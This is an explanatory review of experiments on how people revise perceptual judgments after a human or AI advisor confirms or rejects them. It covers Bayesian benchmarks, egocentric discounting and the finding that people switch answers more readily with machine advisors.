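# How people change their answers when an AI or human advisor confirms or rejects their choice

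## How advice is tested in perceptual decision tasks

Research on advice taking concerns how people revise a judgment after learning the answer of an advisor, who may be a person or an AI system. People may grow more confident in their answer if the advisor agrees, and may change it or keep it with less confidence if the advisor disagrees. Some experiments also track what people do after a decision turns out to be wrong. Much of the evidence comes from very simple visual judgments, in which the experimenter knows the right answer and controls the advice.

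Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, ran a typical version of the task online. Two boxes of scattered dots appear side by side for 300 milliseconds, and the participant has to decide which box held more. They answer by clicking on a horizontal bar. A click to the left of the middle means the left-hand box, and the further the click is from the middle, the more confident the answer. Then the advisor's answer appears. *General method*, a thesis chapter with more detail on the same task, describes the advisor as a blank portrait with a speech bubble reading "I think it was on the RIGHT". Two seconds later the participant may answer again on the same bar, where a mark shows their first click. They can leave the answer where it was, move it outward or inward, or cross the midpoint to choose the other box. Only some experiments reveal the correct box before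 the next trial.

Psychologists call this sequence of first answer, advice and final answer the judge-advisor system, with the participant as the judge. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 independent datasets that used it and describes it as the most common way to measure advice taking. Early studies used human advisors. Later researchers kept the procedure but replaced the human advisor with an algorithm, and the review *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) takes its list of topics from the older literature on human advice. Researchers in this field use the term "AI" loosely. Baines and colleagues apply it to chatbots, robots and plain decision-support software.

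### Why dots

Asking people which of two boxes holds more dots gives experimenters control, although *General method* acknowledges that hardly anyone needs advice on this outside a laboratory. One box holds 200 + *d* dots and the other 200 − *d*, so every trial has a correct answer against which the experimenter can score the first answer, the advice and the final answer. Each trial takes seconds. In most of Jaquiery and Yeung's dot experiments, participants made 120 practice judgments and then three blocks of 60 with advice, typically in well under an hour. The advice is also believable, because the boxes appear so briefly that someone else really might have seen them better.

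The number *d* sets the difficulty, and the software keeps adjusting it to the individual by a rule known as a two-down, one-up staircase. After two correct answers in a row, the difference between the boxes shrinks by a step. After a single error it grows by a step. *PSYCHOACOUSTICS*, a paper on software for hearing tests, explains where this rule settles. Let *p* be the chance of a correct answer at some level of difficulty. The task gets harder only after two correct answers, which has probability *p*². It gets easier after an immediate error (1 − *p*) or after a correct answer followed by an error (*p*(1 − *p*)), and these two add up to 1 − *p*². The upward and downward pulls balance when

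$$p^2 = 1 - p^2, \qquad p = \sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.707.$$

If difficulty rises and falls in equal steps, the task soon gets harder for participants who are right more than about 71 percent of the time and easier for those who are right less often. Participants therefore end up equally accurate however sharp their eyesight is, but they judge different stimuli.

Confidence normally rises with accuracy. If one group of participants were right 90 percent of the time and another 60 percent, a difference in how readily they took advice might reflect only a difference in skill. The staircase removes that explanation. Confidence still varies from trial to trial, since some random patterns of dots happen to be easier to read than others. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, tuned difficulty in a different way. They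 asked participants which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern, and adjusted the faintness after every eight trials until accuracy stayed between 60 and 75 percent.

The other common stimulus is random-dot motion. In the version used in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), about 55 dots fill a circle for half a second. Some drift in a common direction while the rest vanish and reappear at random, and the participant reports the direction of the drift. The share of dots that move together, called the coherence, sets the difficulty, as *d* does with the boxes. *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026) used seven coherence levels for a left-or-right judgment, from 100 percent, where the motion is plain, to 0 percent, where there is no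 common direction and participants can only guess.

### Confirmation, rejection and two kinds of switch

A trial is a confirmation when the advisor's answer matches the participant's, and a rejection when it differs. These terms describe only whether the answers match, and either party may be wrong. A participant makes an answer switch when their final answer differs from their first.

A strategy switch is a higher-level change, and studying it requires a more elaborate task. In *Choice confidence bridges credit assignment to levels of decision hierarchy* (Mousavi Harris, Esmaily and colleagues, 2024), participants watched moving dots and then reported their direction in one of two "environments", an upper and a lower set of answer bars. Only one environment is correct at any time, and the correct one changes without warning every few trials. Feedback is positive only if both the direction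 and the environment are right, so an error could mean that the participant misread the dots or that the environment changed. A participant who moves to the other environment on the next trial has made a strategy switch.

This design also shows the partner's answer before the participant has given one, the reverse of the usual order, so there are no answer switches to count. Confirmation here means that the participant gave the same answer as the advice already on the screen, and the advice may have helped produce the match. In a judge-advisor trial, the participant first answers before seeing the advice, so the advice cannot have influenced that answer. The analysis depends on errors on easy trials, which are rare, and each participant therefore had to complete many trials. So Mousavi Harris and colleagues tested only four people, each for 1,200 trials without advice and 1,200 with it, after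 at least 1,000 training trials.

### Why confirmation is harder to measure

Researchers usually measure how often people switch answers only on rejection trials, where the advisor disagrees with their choice. With two options, a person who switches after a confirmation moves to an answer that neither they nor the advisor gave, and almost nobody does this. Sanchez, Tomei and colleagues (2024), in *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell*, recorded 8,064 trials of a random-dot task and found one such switch. They analysed switches only on rejection trials, as did Colombatto and Fleming. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a mathematical comparison of ways to combine human and AI decisions, assumes that people never change their mind when the AI agrees.

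Measuring how often people switch as a share of all trials, rather than as a share of rejections, can change a study's conclusion. Suppose a person switches on 40 percent of rejections, whoever the advisor is. They would switch on about 15 percent of all trials with an advisor who agrees on 63 percent of trials, and on about 9 percent with one who agrees on 77 percent. The second advisor would look much less persuasive when switches are counted over all trials, even though the person responds to rejections from both in the same way.

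Advice may not cause every switch, even on trials where the advisor rejects the participant's choice. In *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, participants judged moving dots by reaching toward a target. They had no advisor, yet on some trials they started toward one target and then swerved to another. The cleanest baseline for measuring the effect of advice would be trials on which people answer twice without seeing advice in between.

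People hardly ever change their answer after an advisor confirms it, so the effect of confirmation has to be measured in their confidence or in later behaviour, such as the strategy switch. Some studies cannot detect this effect. For example, *Algorithm, expert, or both*, an experiment with a machine-learning advisor, showed the advice only when it differed from the participant's first decision.

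The change from first to final confidence within a trial is a safer measure of the effect of advice than final confidence alone. Suppose a participant is right 71 percent of the time and an advisor 80 percent of the time, with independent errors, meaning that the advisor is no more likely to be wrong on the questions the participant gets wrong. About 91 percent of the first answers the advisor confirms are then correct, against 38 percent of those it rejects. People tend to be surer when they are right, so final confidence would be higher after confirmation even if nobody read the advice. A similar problem affects comparisons among people who keep their answer, because those who do so after a rejection are likely to be the ones who were confident to begin with. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* looked for effects of a robot's agreement on confidence in this group.

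*General method* calls this change, counted in the direction of the advice, the influence of the advice. The ends of the scale limit how large it can be. On a bar that extends 55 points to either side, someone who starts at 42 can gain at most 13 points after a confirmation but can lose up to 97 after a rejection. Unless corrected, this asymmetry makes rejection look more powerful than confirmation. The chapter corrects for it by capping both at the smaller figure, so a fall from 42 to 2 counts as 13 points instead of 40. The cap reduces the measured influence most when a nearly certain person gives way, and the chapter notes that these may be the most interesting cases.

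### Estimates on a scale

Many advice experiments ask for a quantity, such as a distance or a date, and then the final answer can land anywhere between the first answer and the advice. The standard measure is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives a simple example. A participant estimates a flight distance at 400 km, sees advice of 500 km and settles on 450 km. They have moved 50 km out of a possible 100, so the advice has a weight of 0.5. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it fully scores 1. Researchers usually reset values above 1 to 1, and negative values, where the person moved away from the advice, to 0. Resetting negative values can bias the average upward. If a person's answers only vary randomly around their first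 estimate, the reset removes the movements away from the advice but keeps those toward it, so the average comes out slightly above 0.

This measure also cannot capture the effect of confirmation. When the advice equals the first answer, the denominator is zero, and *Belief Revision and Delusions* points out that keeping one's answer then looks the same as following the advisor. That study excluded the 2.33 percent of answers where this happened. Zonca and colleagues, whose participants could point in any direction around a circle, excluded trials where the advice was less than five degrees from the participant's first answer.

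The average weight a person gives to advice can also mislead. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) draw on this warning from Soll and Larrick's earlier work in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. A person who ignores the advice on 70 percent of trials and adopts it completely on the other 30 percent has a mean weight of 0.3, but so does a person who moves 30 percent of the way toward the advice every time. Only the first person ever adopts the advice completely, and distinguishing the two requires the whole distribution of weights. Love and colleagues therefore used many near-identical judgments of the proportion of blue to orange in a display, which let them examine each participant separately.

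### Programmed advisors

In these experiments, a program, not another person, usually generates the advice. For a two-option task, it needs only two numbers: how often to agree when the participant is right, and how often to agree when the participant is wrong. Jaquiery and Yeung set these at 80 and 20 percent to produce an advisor with 80 percent accuracy. Researchers can also vary how often the advisor agrees while keeping its accuracy the same, which they could not do so precisely with human volunteers. For example, if the participant is right 71 percent of the time, agreement rates of 84 and 61 percent produce an advisor that is right on about 71 percent of trials and agrees on 77 percent. Rates of 66 and 17 percent give the same accuracy, but the advisor agrees on only 52 percent of trials.

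Experimenters also have to choose how accurate the advice is. *I know better! Emerging metacognition allows adolescents to ignore false advice* set the advice's accuracy at 70 percent, to match the participants' own, because people might always follow perfect advice and ignore advice no better than chance.

Because the advice is programmed, researchers can attach different labels to the same advice. Sanchez and colleagues told participants that they would see the recorded answers of another person in some blocks and of a machine-learning algorithm in others. Both partners were fictitious and were programmed to be equally accurate. Colombatto and Fleming likewise used one set of rules to generate the choices of "another participant" and of a "computer algorithm". If people treat the two differently, the quality of the advice cannot be the reason. Researchers also know exactly how reliable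 the advice is, so they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the answer an ideal participant would reach and compare real participants' answers with it.

Advice in these tasks is less realistic than advice in everyday life, and some studies rely on deception. Mousavi Harris and colleagues told participants that their partners were other people taking part at the same time, and a study of this kind depends on participants believing it. Zonca and colleagues avoided this problem by presenting their advisors openly as artificial agents. But people may treat an obviously artificial advisor as just another cue on the screen and learn its value much as they would learn the value of a coloured light, a concern that *General method* raises about its own advisors. *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor’s perceived level of trustworthiness* gave its advisors deep-fake faces to make them more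 lifelike. Even so, advisors in these tasks give at most an answer and a statement of confidence, without reasons, and participants cannot question them.

Colombatto and Fleming's advice experiment is also limited in what it can show about AI, because the supposed algorithm's accuracy at each level of difficulty came from the record of an earlier human participant. This makes the comparison of labels fair, but it also means that the "algorithm" made more errors on the trials that people find hard. Real AI systems can fail on images that people find easy and succeed on ones that people find hard, and a person who works with such a system has to learn which images those are.

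## What updating on accuracy alone predicts, and how people depart from it

To tell whether people rely on advice too much or too little, researchers need a standard for how much the advice should have changed their beliefs. For a task with two options, Bayes' rule provides one using only the chance that the participant is right and the chance that the advisor is right. Someone who revises their belief using only these two numbers is doing accuracy-based updating.

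### The rule for two options

Let *c* be the participant's confidence, meaning their own estimate of the chance that their first answer is correct, and let *a* be the advisor's accuracy. Assume independent errors, so that the two probabilities multiply. The advisor can then confirm the first answer in two ways. Either both are right, which has probability *ca*, or both have picked the same wrong option, which has probability (1 − *c*)(1 − *a*). After a confirmation, belief in the first answer should equal the share of these cases in which both are right:

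$$P(\text{first answer right} \mid \text{confirmation}) = \frac{ca}{ca + (1-c)(1-a)}$$

After a rejection, exactly one of the two is right, and the same reasoning gives

$$P(\text{first answer right} \mid \text{rejection}) = \frac{c(1-a)}{c(1-a) + (1-c)a}$$

If *c* and *a* are both 0.75, then in 16 typical trials both parties are right on nine, both are wrong on one, only the participant is right on three, and only the advisor is right on three. The advisor confirms ten answers, of which nine are right, so belief should rise to 0.90. It rejects six, of which three are right, so belief should fall to 0.50, meaning that both answers are equally likely to be right. The table adds two cases with a slightly better advisor.

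| Confidence *c* | Advisor accuracy *a* | Belief after confirmation | Belief after rejection | Best response to rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Either answer |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.27 | Switch |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.69 | Keep |

In the first row, confirmation adds 15 percentage points and rejection takes away 25, which looks lopsided. The difference disappears if we express belief as odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Confidence of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. Confirmation multiplies the odds by *a*/(1 − *a*), which is 3 here, and gives 9 to 1. Rejection divides them by the same factor and gives 1 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying and dividing become adding and subtracting:

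$$\text{log-odds after advice} = \ln\frac{c}{1-c} \pm \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

with a plus sign for confirmation and a minus sign for rejection. The two shifts are equal and opposite. An experimenter who measured them in percentage points would find that rejection has the larger effect, even on a perfect Bayesian.

Under these formulas, switching after a rejection is the better bet if (1 − *c*)*a* is greater than *c*(1 − *a*), which simplifies to *a* > *c*. A confirmation from an advisor that does better than chance can only raise belief in the first answer, so there is never a reason to switch after one.

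This rule can make a person more accurate than either party alone, but only if their confidence varies. Suppose the advisor is right 80 percent of the time, and the participant is right 60 percent of the time on half the trials and 90 percent on the other half. The participant averages 75 percent alone, but 85 percent if they take the advisor's answer on the hard half and keep their own on the easy half. A participant with the same confidence on every trial could at best match the more accurate party.

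The symmetry depends on the advisor's errors being independent of the participant's, which is not always true of programmed advisors. The advisor mentioned earlier confirms 84 percent of a person's right answers and 61 percent of their wrong ones. Its confirmations therefore multiply the odds that the answer is right by only 84/61, or about 1.4, while its rejections divide those odds by 39/16, or about 2.4. A participant would be right to react more strongly to this advisor's rejections than to its confirmations.

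### Predictions

Accuracy-based updating makes three testable predictions. If the advisor's errors are independent of the person's, confirmation and rejection should shift the log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions. People should give up a rejected answer when the advisor's accuracy exceeds their confidence and keep it otherwise. And calling the advisor a person or an AI should make no difference once people know how accurate it is, because accuracy, *a*, is the only fact about the advisor in the formulas. A fair test of the last prediction requires that people know the advisor's accuracy. Otherwise they have to estimate it, perhaps from the label or from how often the advisor agrees with them, and then the label can reasonably matter.

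Taken literally, the second prediction is that a person facing an advisor with 80 percent accuracy switches on every rejection when their confidence is 79 percent and on none when it is 81 percent. Nobody behaves like this, but that alone does not refute the model, because confidence is noisy. The number a person reports is a rough reading of a feeling that may have changed a little by the time they decide. Suppose that the confidence they act on scatters around the reported value, with a standard deviation of σ in log-odds. The chance of switching after a rejection is then

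$$P(\text{switch}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{c}{1-c}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *a* = 0.8 and σ = 1, the person switches on 84 percent of rejections when they report 60 percent confidence, 71 percent at 70, 50 percent at 80 and 21 percent at 90. The step has become a gentle slope, although the person is applying the right rule throughout.

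Noise of this kind flattens the curve but leaves its midpoint, where switching passes 50 percent, at *c* = *a*. The midpoint is therefore the better test. Someone who still keeps most rejected answers when the advisor is clearly more accurate is either giving the advice too little weight or overestimating their own accuracy. The midpoint alone does not show which error they are making. For example, a person who reports 90 percent confidence but is right 75 percent of the time may weigh their confidence against the advisor's accuracy perfectly and still ignore an advisor they should follow.

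### Where people switch

Economists have measured this midpoint in a related game. Players take turns guessing which of two possible states is true. Each player sees a private clue, whose reliability everyone knows, and the earlier players' guesses. They should go against their own clue whenever it is more likely wrong than right. Weizsäcker (2010) combined 13 such experiments in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* and found that the average player went against their clue only when the odds against it exceeded 2 to 1.

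Part of that gap came from the method. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) pointed out in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on the earlier paper, that Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the clues from the data, although the true values were known. They simulated players who understood the odds correctly but chose with some noise. Under Weizsäcker's method, these players seemed to need a chance of up to 0.66 that their clue was wrong before they went against it half the time. With the true values, the estimate was the correct 0.50.

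Ziegelmeyer and his co-authors then applied the true values to 30,683 real decisions by 2,948 people. The midpoint fell from Weizsäcker's 0.68 to 0.61, which is closer to 0.50 but still reliably above it. Players made the better choice 92 percent of the time when they should have kept to their own clue, and 60 percent when they should have followed others. In the second situation they lost little money, earning 87 percent of what the best choices would have paid. If the 0.61 midpoint also held in a dot task, a person with 70 percent confidence would start to give way to an advisor whose accuracy was about 78 percent, not 70.

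These players chose only once, after seeing everything, so reluctance to take back a public commitment cannot explain why they favoured their own clue.

In a variant of the game, described in *Non-Bayesian updating in a social learning experiment* (de Filippis, Guarino and colleagues, 2022), participants saw another person's choice, stated a belief, and then received their own clue. They gave the clue the weight that Bayes' rule prescribes when it confirmed their stated belief, but too much weight when it contradicted that belief. If they had simply overrated their own information, they would have done so in both cases. The paper supports the explanation that people are unsure how far to trust the other person, and trust them less when their own evidence conflicts with that person's choice. In the usual advice task, people make their own judgment before seeing anyone else's, so the result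 may not apply directly.

### Egocentric discounting

Giving one's own judgment more weight than its accuracy warrants is called egocentric discounting. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with numerical estimates, where the right weight of advice also follows from accuracy. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the final answer with the smallest expected squared error gives the advice a weight of

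$$w = \frac{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{advisor}}^2}$$

where each σ is the typical size of that party's errors. Equally good parties should meet in the middle, at 0.5. An advisor whose errors are typically half as large as the participant's deserves a weight of 0.8.

People usually move well under halfway from their own answer toward an advisor's. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, participants moved 32 percent of the way toward advisors described as poor, 37 percent toward those described neutrally and 48 percent toward those described as good. The description of the advisor was the only characteristic that independently predicted the overall weight given to advice. Age, gender and the individualism of the participants' culture had no detectable effect. Participants sensibly gave more weight to advisors described as better, but even those described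 as good got slightly less than the 50 percent that an equally accurate advisor deserves.

People consistently resist new information when it comes as advice, but not when they revise probability estimates in general. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* notes that in the general case, people sometimes cling to their prior beliefs and sometimes neglect them.

Giving advice a weight below 0.5 is an error only if the advisor is as good as the participant, and in many studies participants cannot know whether that is true. A fair test has to give them this information and then compare what they do with what they could have done on each trial.

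### Seven artificial advisors

Zonca and colleagues built such a test from the moving-dots task in which participants point in any direction around a circle. An answer counted as accurate if it fell within ten degrees of the true direction. On each trial, participants gave a direction and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 percent, then saw the advisor's direction and confidence. They gave a final direction before learning the true one. Better answers earned more money. The analysis covers 89 people, 46 in the first experiment and 43 in the second.

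Each participant worked with seven artificial advisors, for 54 trials each. The software generated each advisor from the participant's own record, so that it differed from the participant in at most one respect. One advisor was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, and another was 20 points less accurate. Two were as accurate as the participant, but one was 20 points more confident on average and the other 20 points less. Two others differed in how well their confidence tracked their accuracy, a property called metacognitive sensitivity. One was reliably more confident when it was right, while the other's confidence carried no information about its accuracy. The seventh matched the participant in all three respects.

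For comparison, the researchers built a Bayesian model that used the same information the participant had: the directions and confidence ratings given by the participant and the adviser, and the feedback from earlier trials. The model estimated how accurate each of them was and how informative their confidence was, then computed the most probable direction of the dots. The researchers defined the advice's ideal influence on each trial as the weight the participant would give it by moving to that direction.

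In the first experiment, participants had to learn about each advisor from feedback. Advice raised their accuracy from 42 to 51 percent on average, and no advisor significantly lowered it. But they were less accurate than the model, and the gap was largest with the best advisors.

| Advisor, compared with the participant | Shortfall from the model, experiment 1 (percentage points) | Shortfall, experiment 2 |
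|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 12 | 10 |
| Confidence tracks accuracy closely | 8 | 6 |
| Copy of the participant | 4 | 4 |
| Less confident | 4 | Not significant |
| More confident | 3, not significant | Not significant |
| Less accurate | 1, not significant | Not significant |
| Confidence carries no information | 0 | Not significant |

Participants gained the most, 16 points, with the more accurate advisor, but they also fell furthest short of what was possible. They finished 6 points below this advisor's own accuracy, so they would have done better by copying all its answers. The model finished about 6 points above the advisor. Even a person much less accurate than the advisor can therefore improve on its answers, but people who weigh the advice badly can lose more accuracy than their own judgment adds.

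#### Two kinds of error

Across all seven advisors, participants were accurate 46 percent of the time and advisors 45 percent. Equal weighting, an influence of 0.5, would therefore have been about right on average, but the advice had an average influence of only 0.36. Influence stayed below 0.5 even for the advisor that was 20 points more accurate. Participants thus showed egocentric discounting, giving the advice too little weight even though they had the evidence to weight it correctly.

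Participants gave more accurate advisors more weight, but the effect was only about a third as strong as in the model. By the fitted slopes, a 20-point advantage in accuracy raised the influence of the advice by about 6 points, compared with about 17 in the model. Zonca and colleagues call this a global-to-local deficit, meaning that people know in general how good an advisor is but fail to apply that knowledge fully on each trial. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), a summary for the public, compares it to accepting that an adviser usually knows more than we do but too often making an exception for the present case.

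Participants also favored themselves when using confidence ratings. They responded to changes in their own confidence almost as strongly as the model predicted, but much too weakly to changes in the advisor's. The shortfall was more than seven times as large for the advisor's confidence as for their own. Yet they gave too much weight to advisors that were always confident, whether or not those advisors were more accurate. A perfectly rational participant would have learned to discount an advisor's constant confidence and to give more weight to an informative advisor when it was unusually confident.

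### What explicit information repaired

Participants may have relied on the advisor too little partly because they did not know how good its advice was. After each block in the first experiment, they estimated how accurate they and the advisor had been. They correctly ranked the more accurate advisor above themselves, but put its lead at about 10 points, half the true figure. Even perfect reasoning from that estimate would have led them to rely on the advisor too little. They also could not tell the advisor whose confidence was informative from the one whose confidence was meaningless.

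In the second experiment, participants no longer had this excuse, because a screen before each block showed their own and the advisor's accuracy and average confidence. It also showed a graph of how confident each tended to be when right and when wrong. The researchers explained how to read the graph but not how to use the information. Feedback continued as before.

In the second experiment, participants could now distinguish the advisors on every property, and they came closer to the model on trials where the advisor was more confident than they were. They were also less overconfident. Their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 16 points (63 against 47 percent), down from 23 points (69 against 46 percent) in the first experiment.

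Participants' use of advice barely changed. Average influence was 0.35, and their overall closeness to the model's weighting did not differ significantly between the experiments. They still relied too little on accuracy and too much on general boldness, and with the more accurate advisor they scored 4 points below the advisor alone. The shortfalls with the two best advisors were each 2 points smaller than in the earlier experiment, but this is weak evidence of improvement because different people took part and the model had better information.

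People varied widely around these averages. The third of participants whose weighting was furthest from the model gained between 0 and 2 points from most advisors, while the closest third gained 13 on average. Good weighting produces accuracy almost by definition, so this contrast mainly shows how much weighting matters. People who were overconfident, or whose confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, weighted advice worse, even though they tended to be less accurate to begin with and so had more to gain from it.

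The model may be a somewhat too demanding standard. The researchers trained it on thousands of agents produced by the same algorithms that generated the advisors, so its starting assumptions already reflected the advisors' typical errors, which participants had to discover for themselves. The model also does not account for mental effort. Neither point explains why people did worse than they would have by copying an advisor they had been told was better. But because answers could fall anywhere on a circle, advisors never strictly confirmed or rejected a choice, so the experiment cannot show whether people respond symmetrically to confirmation and rejection or what their threshold for switching is.

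### Why people discount advice

Raising the stakes did not help, which is some evidence against lack of effort as the explanation. Introzzi (2025), in *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran two follow-up experiments on the same task, with 44 and 55 people, and again told participants how good they and their advisors were. A correct final answer was worth €1 on some trials and €20 on others, with losses half as large. Influence stayed at about 0.41 in one experiment and 0.39 in the other whatever the stake. In the first, participants took three quarters of a second longer over high-stakes decisions and were no more accurate. But participants received an average over trials, with total pay capped at €25, so a single high-stakes answer changed their pay by less than a euro.

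The quality of the advisor mattered more. An advisor that matched the participant had an influence of 0.35 and 0.34 in the two experiments, compared with 0.49 and 0.43 for one that was 20 points more accurate and had well-calibrated, informative confidence. With this better advisor, participants' final accuracy was about the same as the advisor's.

*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists two explanations from the older literature. People may anchor on their first estimate and adjust too little, or they may discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the advisor's. The second explanation fits dot tasks poorly, since there is little reasoning behind a half-second impression. It also fits poorly with the results of *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026). In its three experiments, each member of a pair discovered part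 of the relevant information. Participants gave less weight to what their partner had found than to equally relevant facts they had found themselves. This held when the experimenter passed the information on perfectly, and even when participants saw their partner's information directly.

Confidence and trust also affect how much people use advice. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* reports an average weight of advice of only 0.24 in a study where people were confident in their own estimates and had little trust in the advisor. In two further studies, people used advice more when they were less confident or trusted the advisor more. Reducing overconfidence may not be enough to increase the use of advice, however. In Zonca and colleagues' second experiment, showing people their true accuracy reduced their overconfidence but did not change the average influence of advice.

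*Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, questions whether discounting advice is a mistake. It accepts that participants would earn more in the laboratory by taking more advice, but argues that a general habit of caution may serve them well outside it, where advisors can be careless or dishonest and trusting too readily can do great harm. Zonca and colleagues' advisors were openly artificial, had no motives to suspect and showed their record on every trial, yet participants still moved only about a third of the way toward them. If caution is the cause, evidence about a particular advisor does very little to reduce it.

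## When people give up an answer the advisor rejects

Someone who cared only about accuracy would give up a rejected answer whenever the advisor's accuracy exceeded their own confidence. The experiment by Sanchez and colleagues provides the data needed to test whether people do this: how confident they were before the rejection, how often they then switched, and whether switching made them more accurate.

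Fourteen adults each completed 576 trials in a session of about two and a half hours. On each trial, two clouds of dots, one on each side of the screen, drifted upward at slight angles from vertical for 1.2 seconds. Participants judged which cloud moved closer to vertical, then pressed a key for either "I am sure, it was correct" or "I am not sure". Next they saw the partner's choice, but not the partner's confidence, and either kept or changed their answer. The instructions told them to use the partner's answer if they thought it could make them more accurate.

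In a preliminary session, the researchers found the difference in tilt at which each participant was right 75 percent of the time. The main experiment used that difference for intermediate trials, a smaller one for hard trials and a larger one for easy trials. The fictitious human and the fictitious algorithm were each right on 80 percent of hard trials, 90 percent of intermediate trials and 100 percent of easy trials. Participants knew which partner they had in each block, but not how accurate it was. The researchers told them only that the algorithm, like a human, could make mistakes.

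### Confidence and correctness

The table shows how often participants switched after a rejection.

| First answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 15% | 23% |
| Not sure | 61% | 65% |

Whether participants gave up a rejected answer depended much more on how confident they were in it than on whether it was correct. They were over 40 percentage points more likely to give up an answer they were unsure of than one they were sure of. At the same level of confidence, they were only 4 to 8 points more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one.

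Sanchez and colleagues also report that participants switched 49.2 percentage points more often when they were unsure than when they were sure, and 16.4 points more often when they were wrong than when they were right. These differences are easy to mistake for switch rates.

The 16.4-point difference is larger than either gap between right and wrong answers in the table because it also reflects differences in confidence. Participants were sure of 67 percent of their right answers but only 42 percent of their wrong ones. Combined with the switch rates in the table, these shares imply that participants gave up about 30 percent of rejected right answers and 47 percent of rejected wrong ones, a gap of 17 points. The gap would still have been about 11 points if they had given up right and wrong answers of equal confidence at the same rate.

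Even a perfectly rational person would switch more in line with their confidence than with whether they were right, because they can only see their confidence. Aitchison, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, describe optimal confidence as the chance that a decision is correct given the sensory data. This chance already takes account of everything the person saw that bears on their answer. If a right answer and a wrong one come with the same confidence, the person has no way to tell which one to give up. Among rejected answers, the switch rate for right ones is therefore

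$$P(\text{switch} \mid \text{right}) = \sum_c P(\text{switch} \mid c)\,P(c \mid \text{right})$$

and the formula for wrong answers is the same with "wrong" in place of "right". The person's readiness to switch at each level of confidence, *P*(switch | *c*), is identical in both. Wrong answers lead to more switching only because more of them come with low confidence.

The person in the earlier example is right on 60 percent of trials in the hard half and 90 percent in the easy half, and the advisor is right 80 percent of the time. If the person knows how accurate they are in each half, they should switch after every rejection in the hard half and after none in the easy half. In 100 trials, the advisor will reject 15 right answers, 6 of them in the hard half, and 20 wrong answers, 16 of them in the hard half. The person therefore gives up 40 percent of the rejected right answers and 80 percent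 of the rejected wrong ones. Although they make the best possible use of what they know, whether their first answer was right only roughly predicts when they switch, while their confidence predicts it perfectly.

Confidence predicts switching better than correctness does, but this does not show that people neglect the evidence. Sanchez and colleagues call the result unsurprising because the brain has no direct access to objective information about the world.

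If the confidence rating captured everything a participant knew, correctness would make no difference within each row of the table. The remaining difference of 4 to 8 points may arise because the scale has only two options. "I am sure" covers everything from fairly sure to certain, and participants were probably more certain of the right answers in this group than of the wrong ones. People can also notice a mistake just after they have answered, before they see any advice.

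Some evidence also suggests that confidence affects switching even when accuracy stays the same. Sanchez and colleagues varied how widely the dots' directions spread around the main direction. Some people feel surer when the directions vary a lot, and others when they vary little. Participants switched more often with the kind of motion that made them less sure, though they were no less accurate with it. The researchers used confidence ratings from the same experiment to identify which kind of motion made each person surer, so this analysis shows an association but doesn't cleanly establish causation.

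*Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* reports a more direct test, with 28 participants and no advisor. The researchers changed the display in a way that made participants slightly more confident but no more accurate or faster. Those whose confidence rose more also tended to have a larger drop in how often they changed their minds (correlation −0.69). But the researchers did not control whose confidence would rise most, and those people may have differed in other ways.

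### Did participants switch often enough?

Participants in Sanchez and colleagues' study were right on 76 percent of trials with their first answers and 84 percent with their final answers. If they had copied the partner every time, they would have been right on about 90 percent, the average of the partner's three accuracy levels.

As a rough estimate, if the partner's errors were independent of the participant's at each level of difficulty, the partner would reject about 28 answers in 100 trials, of which 21 would be wrong and 7 right. Participants switched on 47 percent of the wrong answers and 30 percent of the right ones, which would correct about ten errors and lose two right answers. This gain of 8 points matches the observed rise from 76 to 84 percent. Switching on every rejection would have corrected all 21 errors and lost all 7 right answers, for a gain of 14 points, so participants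 missed about 6 points by keeping some of the rejected answers.

Participants were too reluctant to switch even when they felt sure. By the same averages, their sure answers were right about 83 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the partner's. Switching after a rejection was therefore usually the better choice, but participants kept about four in five of these answers. This is underreliance, which means keeping one's own answer when following the advice would have been better. It was not necessarily irrational, because participants did not know how accurate the partner was.

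Participants could have improved their accuracy by switching more often, as the difference between the human and machine blocks shows. They gave up 54 percent of the answers that the machine rejected, but only 35 percent of those that the human rejected. Their final accuracy was 87 percent with the machine and 82 percent with the human. The two partners were equally accurate, and the label had no significant effect on the accuracy of first answers, so participants did better with the machine because they switched more often when it rejected their answers.

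People were also a little less confident when working with the machine, even though they rated their confidence before seeing its answer. They said they were sure on 59 percent of trials in machine blocks and 63 percent in human blocks. This can explain only a small part of the 19-point difference in switching. People switched about 49 percentage points more often when unsure, so being unsure on another 4 percent of trials would raise switching by about 2 points. In the paper's formal mediation analysis, too, most of the label's effect on switching did not pass through confidence.

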